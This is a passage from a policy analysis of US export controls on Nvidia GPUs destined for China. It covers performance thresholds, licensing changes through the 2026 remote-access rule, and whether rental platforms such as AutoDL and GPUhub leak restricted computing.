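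The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The RTX 4090 peaks at about 660 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 5,280. Both are above the main threshold of 4,800. The 4090's usual speed in 16-bit training, 165 trillion, would give only 2,640, so TPP overstates the card's training performance.

The first general rule, in October 2022, required a licence for any chip that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which was just as fast at arithmetic but could exchange data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule didn't cover the 4090 either, which also came out in October 2022, because it has no NVLink.

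A year later Commerce dropped the link test, and both cards needed a licence. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the strict China-wide licensing of 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

### Why consumer cards get easier treatment

Data-centre cards are also subject to a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A dense enough data-centre chip can need a licence with a TPP as low as 1,600, while consumer cards need one only from 4,800.

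The RTX 3090 and the A40, for example, use the same chip design and have TPPs of about 2,270 and 2,390. The A40 needs a licence for export to China because Nvidia sells it for data centres, but the 3090 does not need one. A card's status depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it, so installing 3090s in a data centre does not change theirs.

The 2023 rule also offered a lighter procedure for consumer cards above 4,800, which let exporters ship them if they notified the government in advance and the government didn't object. Nvidia instead made the 4090D, which is just under the threshold.

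| Card | Approximate TPP | When exporters could send it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2,270 | Since its launch in 2020 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2020 to August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | October 2022 to November 2023 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,710 | Since early 2024 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Early 2024 to April 2025 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | Never |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | Probably January to April 2025 |
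| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | Since August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,830 | Never |

The US government stopped unlicensed sales of the A100 to China with a letter to Nvidia in August 2022, before that October's rule. Another letter, in April 2025, did the same for the H20 and chips with similarly fast memory. The reported limit on memory speed was 1,400 gigabytes a second, which would explain why Nvidia replaced the 5090D, at 1,792, with a version at 1,344. The replacement also has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.

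### The H20 and H200 in 2026

The US government began granting licences to export the H20 to China in August 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, eased its policy on the much faster H200 as well. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send H200s or weaker chips to China.

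According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and that applications must explain how the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. That last condition would be difficult for a site like AutoDL, which rents to large numbers of individuals.

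Chinese regulators have also tried to limit purchases of Nvidia cards. In September 2024 they advised AI companies to avoid the H20, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Meyer (2024) in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another card Nvidia had made for China.

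Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that by May 2026 Beijing was requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips, was unenthusiastic about the H200 and was reportedly considering import restrictions. A US licence therefore doesn't guarantee that a Chinese company can buy the H200. These reports are mostly about large companies and data-centre cards, so it's hard to tell how much the pressure affects a company that rents out gaming cards.

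### Did AutoDL's cards enter China lawfully?

Many of the GPUs AutoDL is known to offer could have reached China legally. The 2080 Ti, the 3090 and the older consumer cards have never needed an export licence. The A100 and 4090 each had a period of more than a year when anyone could ship them to China, so their presence on AutoDL doesn't show that someone broke the export rules.

Even if AutoDL's sample stock figure of 2,285 RTX 4090s was real, it is probably old enough that the owners could have bought all those cards before the licence requirement began. They would have had to get any cards added since then another way, such as by buying them second-hand inside China or importing them without a licence.

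The 5090 is different because it has needed an export licence since launch. But the evidence for it comes from GPUhub's stock example, which appears to be for Singapore, and the United States didn't generally require a licence to ship there until November 2026.

### What the press found

In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. According to the text reproduced by Low (2024), four small Chinese cloud providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s ($0.75 per card), while small American providers charged about $10 ($1.25 per card). People in the industry told the newspaper that the low prices reflected a plentiful supply of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* calls the finding a sign of widespread smuggling and a strong resale market.

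The newspaper doesn't name the four providers when it gives their prices, so the finding isn't evidence about AutoDL. The low prices are also weak evidence of smuggling. Chinese companies could buy A100s freely for about two years, and by 2024 those cards were old enough for their owners to accept lower rents. Cheaper electricity or weak demand could also have lowered prices. The price does show that small customers in China could easily rent a restricted card.

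The evidence of leakage is better for newer consumer cards. In November 2023, technology news sites reported that Chinese workshops were taking 4090s apart and moving the chips to new circuit boards with blower fans, so that more cards would fit in a server. TMTPost's account of the market in late 2026 shows that blower-fan 4090s and 5090s were ordinary investments with well-known prices. The 5090s are hard to explain without unlicensed imports, since there is no sign that Washington approved large shipments. TMTPost doesn't connect any of this trade to AutoDL.

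### Renting out cards inside China

Importing a card lawfully doesn't settle whether a company may rent it out. For years US rules hardly restricted such rentals. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese law doesn't seem to prevent rentals, since state-owned China Telecom openly advertises A100s for rent.

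One important exception is that US rules forbid anyone to buy, sell, use or service a controlled item they know was exported illegally. In principle, this covers a rental company that knowingly runs smuggled cards, but the US government would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business outside China.

The position became less clear on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China. It applies to data centres "wherever located", which, read literally, includes those in China.

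The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, counted at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The next table shows roughly how many cards it takes to reach that threshold.

| Card | Approximate TPP | Cards needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 2,270 |
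| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 1,790 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

AutoDL's 2,285 RTX 4090s would come to about 12.06 million, just over the threshold. The 3080 Tis and A4000s in the same example are too weak to count. This total doesn't establish that the rule covers AutoDL, because even if the stock figure is right, the cards may be in several unconnected data centres. The rule also concerns computing supplied to companies, while many of AutoDL's customers are students and other individuals. However, if outside data centres supply the machines to Seetacloud, officials might treat Seetacloud as the Chinese company receiving the computing.

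Commerce's rule mainly targets data centres outside China. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in "third countries". ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The rule changes little for a data centre in China buying new cards, because sending a 4090 or 5090 there already required a licence.

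The rule could matter more for cards already in place. Data centres that were providing computing above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If those restrictions included being put on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, a rental company could lose legal access even to cards such as the 4090D. Nothing suggests that the US government is considering this for AutoDL.

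### Renting from abroad

A Chinese user can also rent a GPU outside China. When Tan wrote in May 2026, this was legal even if the data centre was in the United States. Companies were doing it on a large scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider.

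The November rule targets deals like these. If INF Tech's chips are about as powerful as B200s, they total around 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Tencent's would total 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. The rule doesn't ban such rentals outright, because Commerce will consider licence applications case by case. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals significant but contestable.

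A student in China who rents one 5090 abroad uses about 0.06% of the threshold, and the rule is not about individuals. But because the threshold applies to a data centre's combined supply, an operator close to it might turn away small Chinese companies rather than apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing for Chinese companies separate from the rest.

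The rule could matter a great deal to GPUhub. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. GPUhub's sample stock lists 2,850 RTX 5090s, apparently in Singapore. If those cards were real, they alone would total about 19 million TPP, although the threshold counts only computing supplied to Chinese companies.

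Whether GPUhub needed a licence also depends on who owns it, which is unknown. Before November, an independent Singapore company could generally buy 5090s without a licence, but one with a Chinese parent could not, because the rules already covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Congress may go further with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to export control law, including access that a provider allows through recklessness or negligence. The act would give Commerce clearer power to regulate overseas rental, but wouldn't itself ban it. Tan explains that it would also extend that power to data centres in the United States, where Commerce has few tools because a sale between American companies isn't an export.

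The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. There is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since.

### Do platforms like AutoDL undermine the controls?

One view is that sites like AutoDL show the controls failing to keep restricted GPUs out of reach in China. The United States restricts exports of the 4090, yet people in China can rent one for a few yuan. Renting also makes each restricted card more useful, because a card that would sit idle in one person's computer can serve many people in a week.

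The other view is that the controls were never meant to stop such small-scale work. The November rule's stated concern is computing on a scale that can train or run advanced models with military or intelligence uses. By a rough comparison, AutoDL is far below that scale.

Suppose that all 2,285 of the RTX 4090s exist, that one customer could rent them all at once, and that they would run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The last assumption is generous because the links between consumer cards are slow. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The table shows how long that would take on AutoDL's cards, on Tencent's rented B200s and on the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024, all at 40% of peak.

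| Machines | Peak operations per second | Time to train GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,285 RTX 4090s | 0.38 quintillion | 4.2 years |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent) | 34 quintillion | 17 days |
| 100,000 H100s (xAI, 2024) | 99 quintillion | 6 days |

The xAI cluster has about 260 times the computing power of AutoDL's cards, and the largest clusters have grown since 2024. Even if AutoDL now has ten times as many 4090s, it would be a poor place to train a frontier model. Its customers also rent the cards separately, and the cards may not be in the same city.

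Running a finished model for many users also matters, and it is easier to divide among separate cards than training is. AutoDL's elastic deployment does this kind of work. A few thousand 4090s could serve many people with models small enough to fit in 24 gigabytes. They could also support many research projects on the scale of Luo and colleagues' small language model.

The two views are compatible because each is based on a different goal for the controls. If the goal is to keep every restricted card out of China, the open trade in 5090s shows that the controls have clearly failed, but if it is to slow the training of frontier models, Tencent's 15,000 B200s matter far more than a gaming card that a student rents for an afternoon. The available evidence about AutoDL better supports the view that its use is small-scale. The argument that AutoDL is a leak in the controls relies on evidence from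 the wider Chinese market, and would hold only if many of AutoDL's restricted cards arrived after the rules changed.
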